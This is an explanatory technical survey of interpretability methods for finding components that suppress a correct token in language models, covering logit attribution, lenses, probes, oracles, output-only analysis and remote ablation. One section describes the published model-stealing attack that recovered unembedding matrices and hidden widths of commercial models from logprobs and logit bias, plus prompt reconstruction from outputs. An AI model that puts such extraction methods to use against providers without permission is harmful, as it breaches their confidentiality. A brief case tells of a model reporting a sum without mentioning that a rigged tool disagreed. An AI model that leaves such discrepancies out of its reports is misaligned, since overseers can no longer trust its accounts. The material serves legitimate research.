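MLP blocks are simpler. The regression uses the neurons' recorded values and has one unknown per neuron, or 3,072 for a block in GPT-2 Small. These fits are also derivations, and any error in *r* carries over into them.

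### Components that only erase

With the weights available, direct logit attribution has identified suppressors that later passed a causal test. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied it to a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku-style grid. Some heads lowered the logits of digits already present in the rows or columns they covered. When the researchers replaced two of these heads' outputs with averages, the suppressed logits rose by 1.43 and 1.69, while the logits used for comparison fell by about 0.2. (These heads help the model, because a repeated digit would be wrong.)

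Other attribution methods can miss suppressors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which also works with logits, reports that its method fails to find mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

Direct attribution has a different weakness, which is that a component can have a large negative contribution simply because it removes something an earlier component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied this in a four-layer transformer. They measured how much of a write *b* was present in another vector *a* with the projection ratio:

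PR(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / |*b*|²

The ratio is 1 if *a* contains all of *b*, 0 if it contains none, and −1 if it contains the exact opposite. For one head in the first layer, the ratio between the residual stream and the head's write stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention block, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction. Removing the early head's write from the information that these six heads copy kept the ratio at 0.91, so they were erasing that write in particular.

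The erasure distorted the attributions. On average, the erasing heads cancelled 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the margin between the model's top two tokens. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct attribution credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head's contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text as input, so it was not using the prompt. The same change greatly altered the contributions of the four other heads they tested.

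An investigator could therefore mistake the early head for the source of the model's knowledge and the erasing heads for the parts that suppress it. Removing the erasing heads could raise the margin, so they might meet the definition of suppressors even though the early head contributed no evidence about the answer.

A log is enough to check for this, because the projection ratio uses only recorded vectors. Suppose an earlier head in the worked example had written (−1, −2), which contributes +3. The MLP's write is the exact opposite, so the projection ratio is −1 and the MLP's contribution of −3 would only cancel the head's.

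Janiak and colleagues also recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which is possible if the log contains such prompts, and activation patching, which requires live access to the model. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it does not show how common erasure is in large models.

### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

Attribution explains one margin at a time, while four other tools give a more general reading of a state. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes all four as multiplying a state by a matrix to get scores that people can interpret.

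| Tool | What it scores | Whether a log is enough | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Tokens | Only for token pairs whose *r* the investigator can estimate | Middle layers may use a different format from the last layer |
| Tuned lens | Tokens, after a learned correction for each layer | A version for one margin, by regression | The correction can include the effects of later layers |
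| Linear probe | A property chosen in advance | Yes, with labelled examples | It may detect something correlated with the property, or something the model doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features learned without labels | Yes, with many activations | It may miss features, and people may label features wrongly |

An investigator who has estimated *r* can apply a logit lens for one pair of tokens by normalising the state after any block and taking its dot product with *r*. In the worked example, the normalised margin is +1.41 after the head and −0.39 after the MLP block.

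The tuned lens corrects for differences in format by learning, for each layer, a linear transformation that makes the decoded state match the model's final output as closely as possible. For one pair of tokens, an investigator could instead regress the final margin on the state after each layer, which doesn't require *r*.

However, a lens trained to predict the final output can conceal suppression. Suppose the last MLP block subtracts 4 from the margin on every prompt about a capital. A lens trained on those prompts would include the −4 in its readings at every earlier layer, so the target would seem to be losing before the block acted, and the block would seem to do nothing. The plain logit lens avoids this error, but its readings of middle layers are less reliable.

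For linear probes, the choice of comparison matters most. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons in Pythia 1B that distinguish memorised text from other text. Slonski collected 100 memorised passages, such as famous speeches, and paired each with a similar passage that the model had not memorised. Using 10,000 labelled tokens from these passages, Slonski ranked the neurons by Cohen's *d*:

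*d* = (average on memorised tokens − average on other tokens) / pooled standard deviation

One neuron in layer 10 separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used another neuron from the same layer to label a much larger collection of text, and trained probes that reached 99.9%. The test labels also came from this second neuron, so the 99.9% mostly measures how well the probes reproduce its labels.

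An investigator could look for suppressors by using the same ranking to compare runs where the model missed the target with runs where it chose the target. The two groups should match in wording, subject and length. If most of the failures concern small countries, for example, the top neurons may just respond to small countries. Even with well-matched groups, a neuron that is more active in failures may be responding to the model's uncertainty instead of causing the error.

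Sparse autoencoders train without labels, but a person or another model must then work out what each feature represents. With an estimate of *r*, an investigator can calculate a feature's contribution to the margin in the same way as a block's. The autoencoder doesn't reproduce the state exactly, though, so the remainder may contain part of what a suppressor writes. *Sparse Readout Prism* instead divides the readout difference into features and reports the remainder as a separate term, so that the terms add up to each layer's full contribution.

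Bhalla and colleagues tested whether models use what these tools detect. They raised one score, translated the result back into a state, and checked whether the model's text changed to match. In four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, the two lenses did better than sparse autoencoders and probes on simple topics. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned spurious correlations and that many autoencoder features had the wrong labels. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. These tests steered open-ended writing, so they don't show which tool would best restore a particular token.

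### Attention patterns and errors

Attention patterns alone contain some information about whether an answer is right. An attention pattern is a grid of the weights each token places on every earlier token. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tested this on three StarCoder2 models (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters) as they filled in missing Java code. They trained an image model on 72 million attention patterns and used it to group similar patterns for each head.

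For each of ten tasks, a trained classifier used the group that each head's pattern belonged to to predict whether the code model's answer was correct. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 55% and 70%, with the highest score on the task of predicting the end of a line. On tasks such as filling in a text string, they scored between 55% and 60%.

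Katzy and colleagues then ranked the heads by SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. A head with a high value raised the classifier's confidence that the answer was correct, and a head with a low value reduced it. For each task, they set between 1 and 800 heads to zero and reran the model on 1,000 examples it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking increased the number of correct answers. The largest net gains were 271 correct answers on line endings, in the 15-billion-parameter model, and 112 on text strings, in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing more heads eventually made every originally correct answer wrong and corrected none of the others. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened on text strings when the 200 heads with the highest values or the 100 with the lowest were removed.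 On line endings, it took the 400 highest or the 200 lowest. Removing random heads, or heads with values near zero, caused a more gradual decline.

Removing the heads with the highest values did not hurt from the start, as it should have if the ranking separated helpful heads from suppressors. Both ends of the ranking contained some heads that the model needed and some that it did better without. The SHAP values therefore seem to identify influential heads without showing whether they help or hurt. This is plausible because a head's pattern can indicate that code is difficult even if the head plays no part in the error. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, but they say this needs more research.

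The gain of 271 is 13.6% of the 2,000 examples, which matches the paper's headline improvement. This is the best result from many combinations of task, model and number of heads. The set was also built so that half of the answers were wrong. If the model were usually right, there would be fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that could become wrong.

An investigator could train such a classifier on saved attention weights and a record of which answers were correct. The image model might not need retraining, because it reconstructed patterns from other StarCoder2 models only slightly less accurately than those from the model it was trained on. But setting heads to zero requires live access. Katzy and colleagues demonstrated both steps only on open models.

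### Describing activations in words

Several recent tools use a second language model to describe activations in words. Most of them start from a copy of the model under study, but at least one does not.

An activation oracle answers questions about recorded activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), its prompt contains the layer number, a question, and placeholder tokens where the researchers insert the activations. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target model, as in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks. One of these tasks was to find a secret word that a model would hint at but never state.

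In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a natural language autoencoder from two copies of a language model. They trained one copy to describe an activation in text and the other, cut off at the layer the activation came from, to rebuild the activation from that text. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

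One of their cases resembles a contest between a target and a rival. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, but the researchers needed a separate analysis of the model's features to examine the competition itself. This analysis supported the descriptions, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". Which number counts as the target depends on whether the investigator wants the correct sum or an accurate report of the tool's output.

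*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B to describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models, which shows that the model reading the activations doesn't have to be a copy of the one that produced them. A small trained network, called an adapter, converts the other model's activations into inputs that Qwen can read. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen's answers scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, compared with 0.379 when a copy of Llama read the activations.

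The adapter trains on saved activations and the text that produced them, so in principle a very large log would be enough. The training set contained 469,000 examples for the first stage and 950,000 question-and-answer pairs for the second, and every layer needs its own adapter. The researchers tested the method only on short texts from open models.

If the closed model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, another option is to train a describer on the open model and apply it to the closed model's activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a describer trained on a base model, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies that concealed different words. Given the same prompt, the describer produced a different answer for each of three copies, so it can't have relied on the prompt alone.

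These tools can also produce information that the activation does not contain. In Anthropic's example, a model's activations contain several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, which an oracle might infer itself. Similarly, an oracle that detects "Finland" and "capital" could supply "Helsinki" from its own knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that an oracle can also fail to name a concept that the activation does contain. Even an accurate description wouldn't show which component lowered the target's margin.

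### Direct effects and missing runs

*reward-lens* calls component attribution "purely observational", and so is every other analysis of recorded activations. Researchers who have the weights can trace some of the indirect effects that a direct contribution leaves out. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), for instance, divides a head's contribution among the earlier components that shaped its query, keys and values, but this still describes only the run that took place.

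In the worked example, the MLP block's logged contribution of −3 suggests that the target would win without it, but a later head might lower the margin when that write is missing. If that head wrote nothing in the recorded run, its logged contribution is zero. Comparing the run with others in which the MLP block wrote less would not show whether the head has this effect, because those runs had different prompts and probably differed in other ways too. The investigator would need a run on the same prompt without the MLP's write, which a log of ordinary use doesn't contain.

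## What outputs alone can show

A model's outputs can show how far the correct next token is behind a rival token, and which parts of the prompt widen the gap. But without a record of the model's activations, an investigator can't establish that a component is suppressing the correct token, however many prompts they send.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Two networks could be identical except for two neurons in the last MLP block. In the first network, after "The capital of Finland is", one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Helsinki" and the other subtracts 3. The two neurons have the same input weights, so their activations are always equal. Their output vectors are exact opposites, so their contributions cancel on every prompt. In the second network, both output vectors are zero. The two networks therefore give every token the same logit on every prompt, apart from rounding.

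If the normalisation scale stays fixed, setting the second neuron to zero in the first network would raise Helsinki's margin by 3. That neuron is therefore a suppressor relative to a baseline of zero, while the same neuron in the second network has no effect. A test that uses only prompts and outputs gets identical data from both networks, so it must give the same result for both, and that result will be wrong for one of them.

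The argument also applies to wrong answers. The invented Models A and B both answered "Turku" on one prompt, although only Model A contained evidence for "Helsinki". If two neurons with the same input weights produced Model A's supporting and opposing writes, a single neuron could reproduce their sum on every prompt.

This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The investigator sees outputs and nothing else about the network.
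2. The cancellation is exact on every prompt that the investigator could send.
3. The investigator has no reason to rule out either network in advance.

The third premise is the easiest to challenge. Developers often train models with a penalty on large weights, which would shrink a pair of neurons that have no net effect. But Janiak and colleagues found heads that erase most of what an earlier head wrote, so trained networks do contain components that largely cancel. Real cancellation is also rarely perfect, so an investigator could look for prompts where the target scores higher because the opposing component is weaker. An investigator who knows that a closed model is a fine-tuned copy of an open one could search the open model for a suppressor and check whether the closed model's outputs fit. Such assumptions can make a suppressor more or less likely, but the evidence for it then depends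 partly on them.

### Rank and margin

A target ranked second with a margin of −0.2 is nearly as likely as its rival. A target ranked thousands of places down with a margin of −12 is about 163,000 times less likely than its rival, and a small change to the prompt probably won't make it the top prediction.

When the provider doesn't return the target's probability but does accept a logit bias, an investigator can still measure the target's margin against the leading token from text alone. A logit bias is a number that the customer adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax, usually to encourage or prevent a word. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the smallest bias that makes it output "Helsinki" equals how far Helsinki's logit is below the leading token's. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues,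 2025) describes finding this value by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

### Recovering the final state

With enough token probabilities, an outsider can learn more than a few margins. Let *h* be the model's final state after normalisation, with *D* entries, and let *u*_i be the readout vector for token *i*. Choosing one token as a reference and subtracting its logprob from another token's gives

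log *p*_i − log *p*_ref = (*u*_i − *u*_ref) · *h*

The softmax total has cancelled, so each difference is a linear measurement of *h*. Stacking *D* of these differences into a vector *y* gives

*y* = *A h*

where the rows of *A* are the differences between readout vectors. The investigator knows *y* but not *A*. If *A* is invertible, *y* contains everything that *h* does, in unfamiliar coordinates. This takes *D* + 1 logprobs. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used *D* + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some readout vectors are almost combinations of others.

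The outputs can't determine the coordinates of the final states. Doubling every readout vector and halving every final state leaves all the logits unchanged, and so does any other invertible linear change to the states with the matching change to the readout vectors. If one state is the average of two others, it is still their average after the unknown map. A linear probe would also work as well on *y* as on *h*, apart from numerical error. But the map can change lengths and angles, so an investigator couldn't use *y* to compute Lu and colleagues' measure of compositional interference, which averages cosines.

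Nazir and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts from the recovered states, which gives some idea of how much information these states contain. Using only the first generated token's distribution, their method exactly recovered 24.3% of test prompts given to Llama 2 Chat. An earlier method, which used the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, recovered 17.0%. On the base version of Llama 2, the two methods recovered 27.0% and 26.6%. The compact version of the distribution therefore seems to lose little or no information. With more generated tokens, their method's recovery rate on Llama 2 Chat rose to 51.1%.

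An investigator could in principle train a probe on such states to test whether they contain the correct answer when the model outputs a wrong one. This is an inference from the algebra, and the usual limits of probes would apply.

### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Outputs from many prompts can also reveal part of a model's weights. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model computes their logits from a final state with only *D* entries, typically a few thousand. Once an investigator has collected *D* linearly independent lists of logits, every further list is a linear combination of them. The number of independent lists therefore gives the width of the residual stream, and the same lists give the unembedding matrix up to an unknown linear map.

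Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on OpenAI models with the company's permission. For under $20, they recovered the full unembedding matrices of two older models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they did not extract those models' matrices and withheld the widths at OpenAI's request.

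In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the method found the width of most of the open models to within one. For GPT-2 Small it returned 757 instead of 768 because, they explain, the output effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The missing dimensions are probably the ones entropy neurons write to, so those writes would be almost invisible even in a recovered final state, and an outsider would see only the flatter distribution they cause.

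Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear. In theory, an attacker could narrow the unknown map to a rotation or reflection, which would preserve angles, but the researchers had no efficient algorithm for this.

In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defences, that providers refuse requests that combine a logit bias with logprobs, a combination that makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

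### What providers offer in late 2026

Google widened access to token probabilities in July 2025, when Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives were available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users have since reported losing them. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer writes that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked until the day of the post, then began to fail with a message that the model does not support logprobs. A report in the same thread that logprobs had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5 conflicts with the account in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The two users may have tested on different dates or used different versions. Google's newer programming interface seems to leave out the option, according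 to a user in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support can differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". A poster in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a GPT-5 series error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs. The same poster suspects that OpenAI's interface may accept some sampling settings without applying them. An investigator should therefore test a logit bias before relying on it, for example by checking that a large one forces an unlikely token.

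Some hosting services still offer more. The request format that Weights & Biases publishes for its service includes options for logit bias, logprobs and the number of top alternatives to return, but not every model on the service necessarily supports them.

Measuring a margin takes two logprobs, but recovering the final state of a model with 4,096 dimensions takes 4,097. If an interface returns only the top 20 logprobs and doesn't accept a logit bias, each prompt provides just 19 linear measurements of the state.

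### A sum without its parts

Even a perfectly recovered final state would not identify a suppressor, because the state is the sum of all the writes. In the worked example for recorded activations, the readout difference was (1, −2) and the final state was (3, 2), which gives a margin of −1 at a scale of 1. These are two of the many ways to reach that state:

| | Head's write | Head's contribution | MLP's write | MLP's contribution |
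|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | (2, 0) | +2 | (1, 2) | −3 |
| Second possibility | (1, 1) | −1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

In the first case the head supports the target but the MLP block outweighs it, while in the second nothing supports the target. The states recorded between the blocks would distinguish the two cases, but the outputs don't contain those states. Using more prompts doesn't help, because the components can write different vectors on each prompt.

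### Removing parts of the prompt

An outsider can't remove a component but can remove a sentence, and then measure how the target's margin changes:

effect of part *s* = margin with *s* removed − margin with *s* present

A positive effect means the part lowers the target's margin. For example, suppose the prompt is "Turku was the capital of Finland until 1812. Today, the capital of Finland is", and Helsinki's margin over Turku is −0.5. If deleting the first sentence raises the margin to +4, that sentence has an effect of 4.5.

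If the provider returns only text, the investigator has to compare how often the target appears with and without the sentence. They need about 350 samples from each version of the prompt for a rise from 10% to 15% to equal two standard errors.

Deleting the sentence also changes the prompt's length and often its grammar. Replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length is a useful check, because a change that appears with any replacement probably has little to do with Turku. A rise in the margin can identify a cause in the prompt, but not the mechanism inside the network. The sentence may have activated a component that lowers "Helsinki" or one that raises "Turku", or it may have made an earlier component retrieve the wrong fact.

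Testing one part at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose a prompt contains two misleading sentences, and either is enough to produce the wrong answer:

| Sentences present | Actual margin | Margin predicted by the linear model below |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2 | −2.75 |
| First only | −2 | −1.25 |
| Second only | −2 | −1.25 |
| Neither | +1 | +0.25 |

Removing either sentence alone has no effect, so a one-at-a-time test would clear both of them.

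A surrogate model can deal with this. It is a simpler model that an investigator fits to the behaviour of the one under study. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the usual procedure. The investigator removes random combinations of parts, records the probability of the model's response each time, and fits a weight for each part:

predicted result = *b* + Σ_i *w*_i *v*_i

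Here *v*_i is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* is a constant. Fitting the surrogate to the four margins above gives *b* = 0.25 and a weight of −1.5 for each sentence. The negative weights correctly show that both sentences work against the target. The surrogate's predictions are not exact, because a linear model can't represent that the second misleading sentence adds nothing to the first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking a surrogate by how well it ranks the effects of removals. They also point out that a surrogate applies to only one prompt, so every new prompt needs its own set of removals.

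To avoid repeating the removals for every prompt, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a surrogate that works across prompts, using attention weights as its inputs. It learns one coefficient for each attention head, which sets how much that head's attention counts towards the influence of each part of the supplied text. They report that it was about as reliable as methods that do repeat the removals. When they used it to discard unimportant parts of the text, models gave better answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. But the surrogate needs recorded attention weights, so someone with only output access can't use it, though they can still use the original, prompt-by-prompt version.

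Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure influence on the response the model gave. For a suppressed target, an investigator would instead measure the target's probability or margin and look for parts with negative weights.

### Sentence attribution from text alone

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate that needs only prompts and responses. They first trained a network to assign an "energy" to each pairing of prompt sentences and response sentences, with low energy for sentences that belong together. The training data contrasted the model's real responses with mismatched ones and with responses from people and other models.

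They then trained a second network, the interpreter, to choose the prompt sentences most relevant to one sentence of the response. Training rewards the interpreter when the chosen sentences fit the response sentence and the remaining ones don't, and penalises it for choosing too many. Once trained, the interpreter runs without querying the language model again.

To check the choices, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then reran each model twice, once with only the chosen facts and once without them. The score is how well the first run preserved the original sentence minus how well the second did, so higher is better. They measured this partly by whether another model judged that the new text implied the original sentence, and partly by how probable the original sentence remained.

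| How the facts were chosen | Llama: implication | Llama: probability | Gemma: implication | Gemma: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| Surrogate fitted to random removals | 0.131 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.147 | 0.289 | 0.014 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.130 |

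The interpreter clearly beats random choice, but the surrogate fitted to random removals does better on every measure. Simple word matching does far better on probability, perhaps because the biographies often repeat the facts word for word. Rezaee and colleagues say their method does better than the models' explanations of themselves, which is true for Llama but not for Gemma on the implication measure.

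The interpreter's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries over many prompts. Training it takes 20,000 queries, whereas fitting a new surrogate takes up to 1,000 for every prompt, so the interpreter uses fewer in total after about 20 prompts. Rezaee and colleagues also demonstrated its use without weights by applying it to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. They reported how often the interpreter's choices agreed with those of other language models. For example, its top choice was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top choices 75% of the time. Such agreement is weaker evidence than rerunning GPT-4o-mini with sentences removed.

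In a suspected case of suppression, the method could suggest which sentences support the wrong answer. It looks for what a response depends on, so it can't directly find a sentence that lowers the probability of a target the model never produced. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, so an investigator would still have to remove a suggested sentence and see whether the model then produces the target.

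### Words that steer reasoning

A small word can affect a model's prediction as much as a whole sentence can. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier word at a time while models reasoned step by step through questions. In one example, a model gave "complete" a probability of 14.4%. Removing an earlier "and" lowered that to 8.5% and made "significant" the top prediction, at 12.1%.

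In one experiment, a word counted as a pivot if removing it changed the model's top prediction, and either the old or the new top prediction was the token the model had actually generated. The researchers then asked the same model whether deleting the pivot would change the next word. The two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivots, depending on the model and the set of questions, and the two Gemma models did so for 10.7% to 46.4%. A model's own account of which words mattered is therefore poor evidence of what influenced its answer.

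To look for a repair, Jiang and colleagues scored each word of the prompt by its influence on the whole response:

influence of word *k* = |average logprob of the response without *k* − average logprob with the full prompt|

The average is over the tokens of the original response. The researchers asked the model whether the response depended on each word, starting with the most influential, and stopped at the first word for which it said no. They then set that word's stored attention keys and values to zero in every layer, so that later tokens could not draw information from its position, and generated the response again.

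The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after suppressing different words.

| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| Most influential word | 44.2 | 67.9 |
| Random candidate | 73.5 | 84.2 |
| Most influential word that the model calls necessary | 71.7 | 82.0 |
| Most influential word that the model calls irrelevant | 81.2 | 87.8 |

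Using influence alone causes a large loss, probably because the most influential word is often a number that the problem needs. Adding the model's judgement produces a gain instead. Averaged over five sets of questions, the gain was 3.9 points for Qwen-3.5-4B and between 1.1 and 1.5 points for the three larger models.

Some of this gain may depend little on the model's judgement of the particular word. Suppressing a fixed list of English function words raised Qwen-3.5-4B's GSM8K score to 75.8%, a rise equal to more than a third of the full improvement. The instructions for the judgement also stated that numbers are almost always necessary and function words almost always filler. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on 300 of the problems with random sampling, Qwen-3.5-4B improved from 74.1% to 79.6%, a gain of 5.5 points compared with the original 8.9.

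The influence score is also limited as a way to find suppression because its absolute value treats a word that supports the response the same as one that opposes it. The response itself may also be wrong. An investigator with a particular target should keep the sign and score the target's margin instead.

Finding influential words requires token probabilities, and scoring a whole response also requires an interface that returns probabilities for text the customer supplies. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI once offered these for prompt tokens but removed the option. The repair by Jiang and colleagues edits stored vectors during a run, so it requires access to the model's internals while it runs. Someone with access only to outputs could instead delete the influential word from the prompt, but Jiang and colleagues avoided this because it shifts the positions of later tokens and changes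 the question. They tested only open models and do not claim that their results extend to closed ones.

### Transfer from small models to larger ones

Another way to study a closed model is to look for a mechanism in an open model and test whether the closed model behaves accordingly. Gong and colleagues tried something like this with interference, using pairs of features that overlap despite having unrelated meanings and that appear in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. For each pair, they started prompts for larger models with short texts that strongly activate one feature, then checked whether tokens associated with the other feature rose into the top 30 predictions.

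| Tokens and larger model | Strongly overlapping features | Weakly overlapping features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Locations, Gemma-2-9B | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Locations, Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers, Gemma-2-9B | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Numbers, Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
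| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Science, Gemma-2-9B | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

Text chosen for strong overlap beat random text in all nine cases by 0.2 to 6 points, though the smallest difference was not statistically significant. In two cases, weakly overlapping features worked better. Gong and colleagues found no clear transfer for several other types of token. The measure is also noisy. On Gemma, even text chosen to activate the location features themselves raised location tokens no more than random text did.

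Gong and colleagues also report success rates above 95% for some types of token, such as locations and names, when they used gradients to steer two of the larger models. They call these models black boxes, but this method requires access to internal activations, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Of the two experiments, an outsider could run only the prompt experiment on a closed model, and they ran it on models with open weights.

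Transfer of this kind is weak evidence about the larger model's components. The experiment did not examine which parts of Llama or Gemma responded to the added text, so it can't show that the same features overlap there. The models may instead have learned the same associations from similar training data. Gong and colleagues found some support for this when they asked GPT-5-mini to compare strongly and weakly overlapping feature pairs with the same measured similarity in meaning. It picked the strongly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the "unrelated" features may therefore be related in ways the similarity measure missed, and text about one could make tokens related to the other more likely without any accidental overlap.

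The experiment also tested whether text could raise tokens into the top 30, not whether it could push a correct token out of first place. Features from a small open model could still help an investigator choose which words to add to or remove from a closed model's prompt. If the correct token's margin then fell as predicted, that would support the claim about the prompt's effect, but different components could be responsible in the two models.

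## Removing a component to see whether the token returns

An investigator who suspects that a component suppresses the target token can rerun the prompt without that component's output. This requires live access to the model, but not a copy of the weights.

### Editing a model on someone else's servers

Researchers can already do this with open models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that Northeastern University developed with a US supercomputing centre. They write the experiment in Python with the NNsight library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, which lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them, and where to write the results back into the model. NDIF's server, which already has the model loaded, carries out these steps while the model processes the prompt. The server returns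 only the values the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the researcher submits the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama-3.1-8B, sets three neurons in the MLP block of layer 16 to 10, and requests the logits. The top token is now "lie". An edit can use only values the model has already computed, so inserting a late activation into an earlier layer takes two runs, one to save the activation and one to insert it.

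In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed three language models (Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J-6B) and an image generator. It also offered other open models on demand, including training checkpoints. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists several DeepSeek-R1 models. *Remote Execution*, from the documentation of a separate tool called lmprobe, states that NDIF accepts only users based in the US, but *Get Started* doesn't mention this restriction.

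NNsight can also return gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. The server computes them in a backward pass, from the output back to the earlier layers. Users can even read the model's parameters, so NDIF provides more than live access. The owner of a closed model could adopt the same design but let outsiders only read and edit activations, which would rule out methods that need gradients.

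Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service partly because most interpretability research uses weak models. Of the papers in their survey published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

### The steps of a removal test

A basic test has five steps:

1. Choose prompts on which the model fails, and fix the target and the rival for each one.
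2. Run each prompt normally and record the margin.
3. Run it again with one component's output replaced.
4. Subtract the first margin from the second, and note whether the target is now the top token.
5. Average over the prompts, then repeat the test for the next component.

The investigator also has to decide at which token positions to replace the component's output. Replacing it only at the last position tests what the component writes there. Replacing it at every position also removes information the component wrote at earlier positions that later heads could use, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the component suppresses the target token directly.

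Because the model got all of these prompts wrong, almost any disturbance will correct a few of them, so the test also needs controls.

### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

Each of the usual replacements (zero, the mean, or a value resampled from another prompt) can do something other than remove the component's contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They gave four open models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert, and asked whether each was true. Suppose a neuron has the value *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, with *m* halfway between them. The dose of a replacement value *v* is

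dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint between those values, which removes whatever distinguishes the two statements.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, and higher values make the model favour "True". The neuron therefore supports the right answer on both.

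| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Mean over other text | 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Resampled from another true statement | 6.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero pushes it far past its value on the false one. On the false statement, setting it to zero pushes the model further towards "False", which is the right answer. Zeroing the neuron therefore raises the margin, so a neuron that supports the right answer looks like a suppressor.

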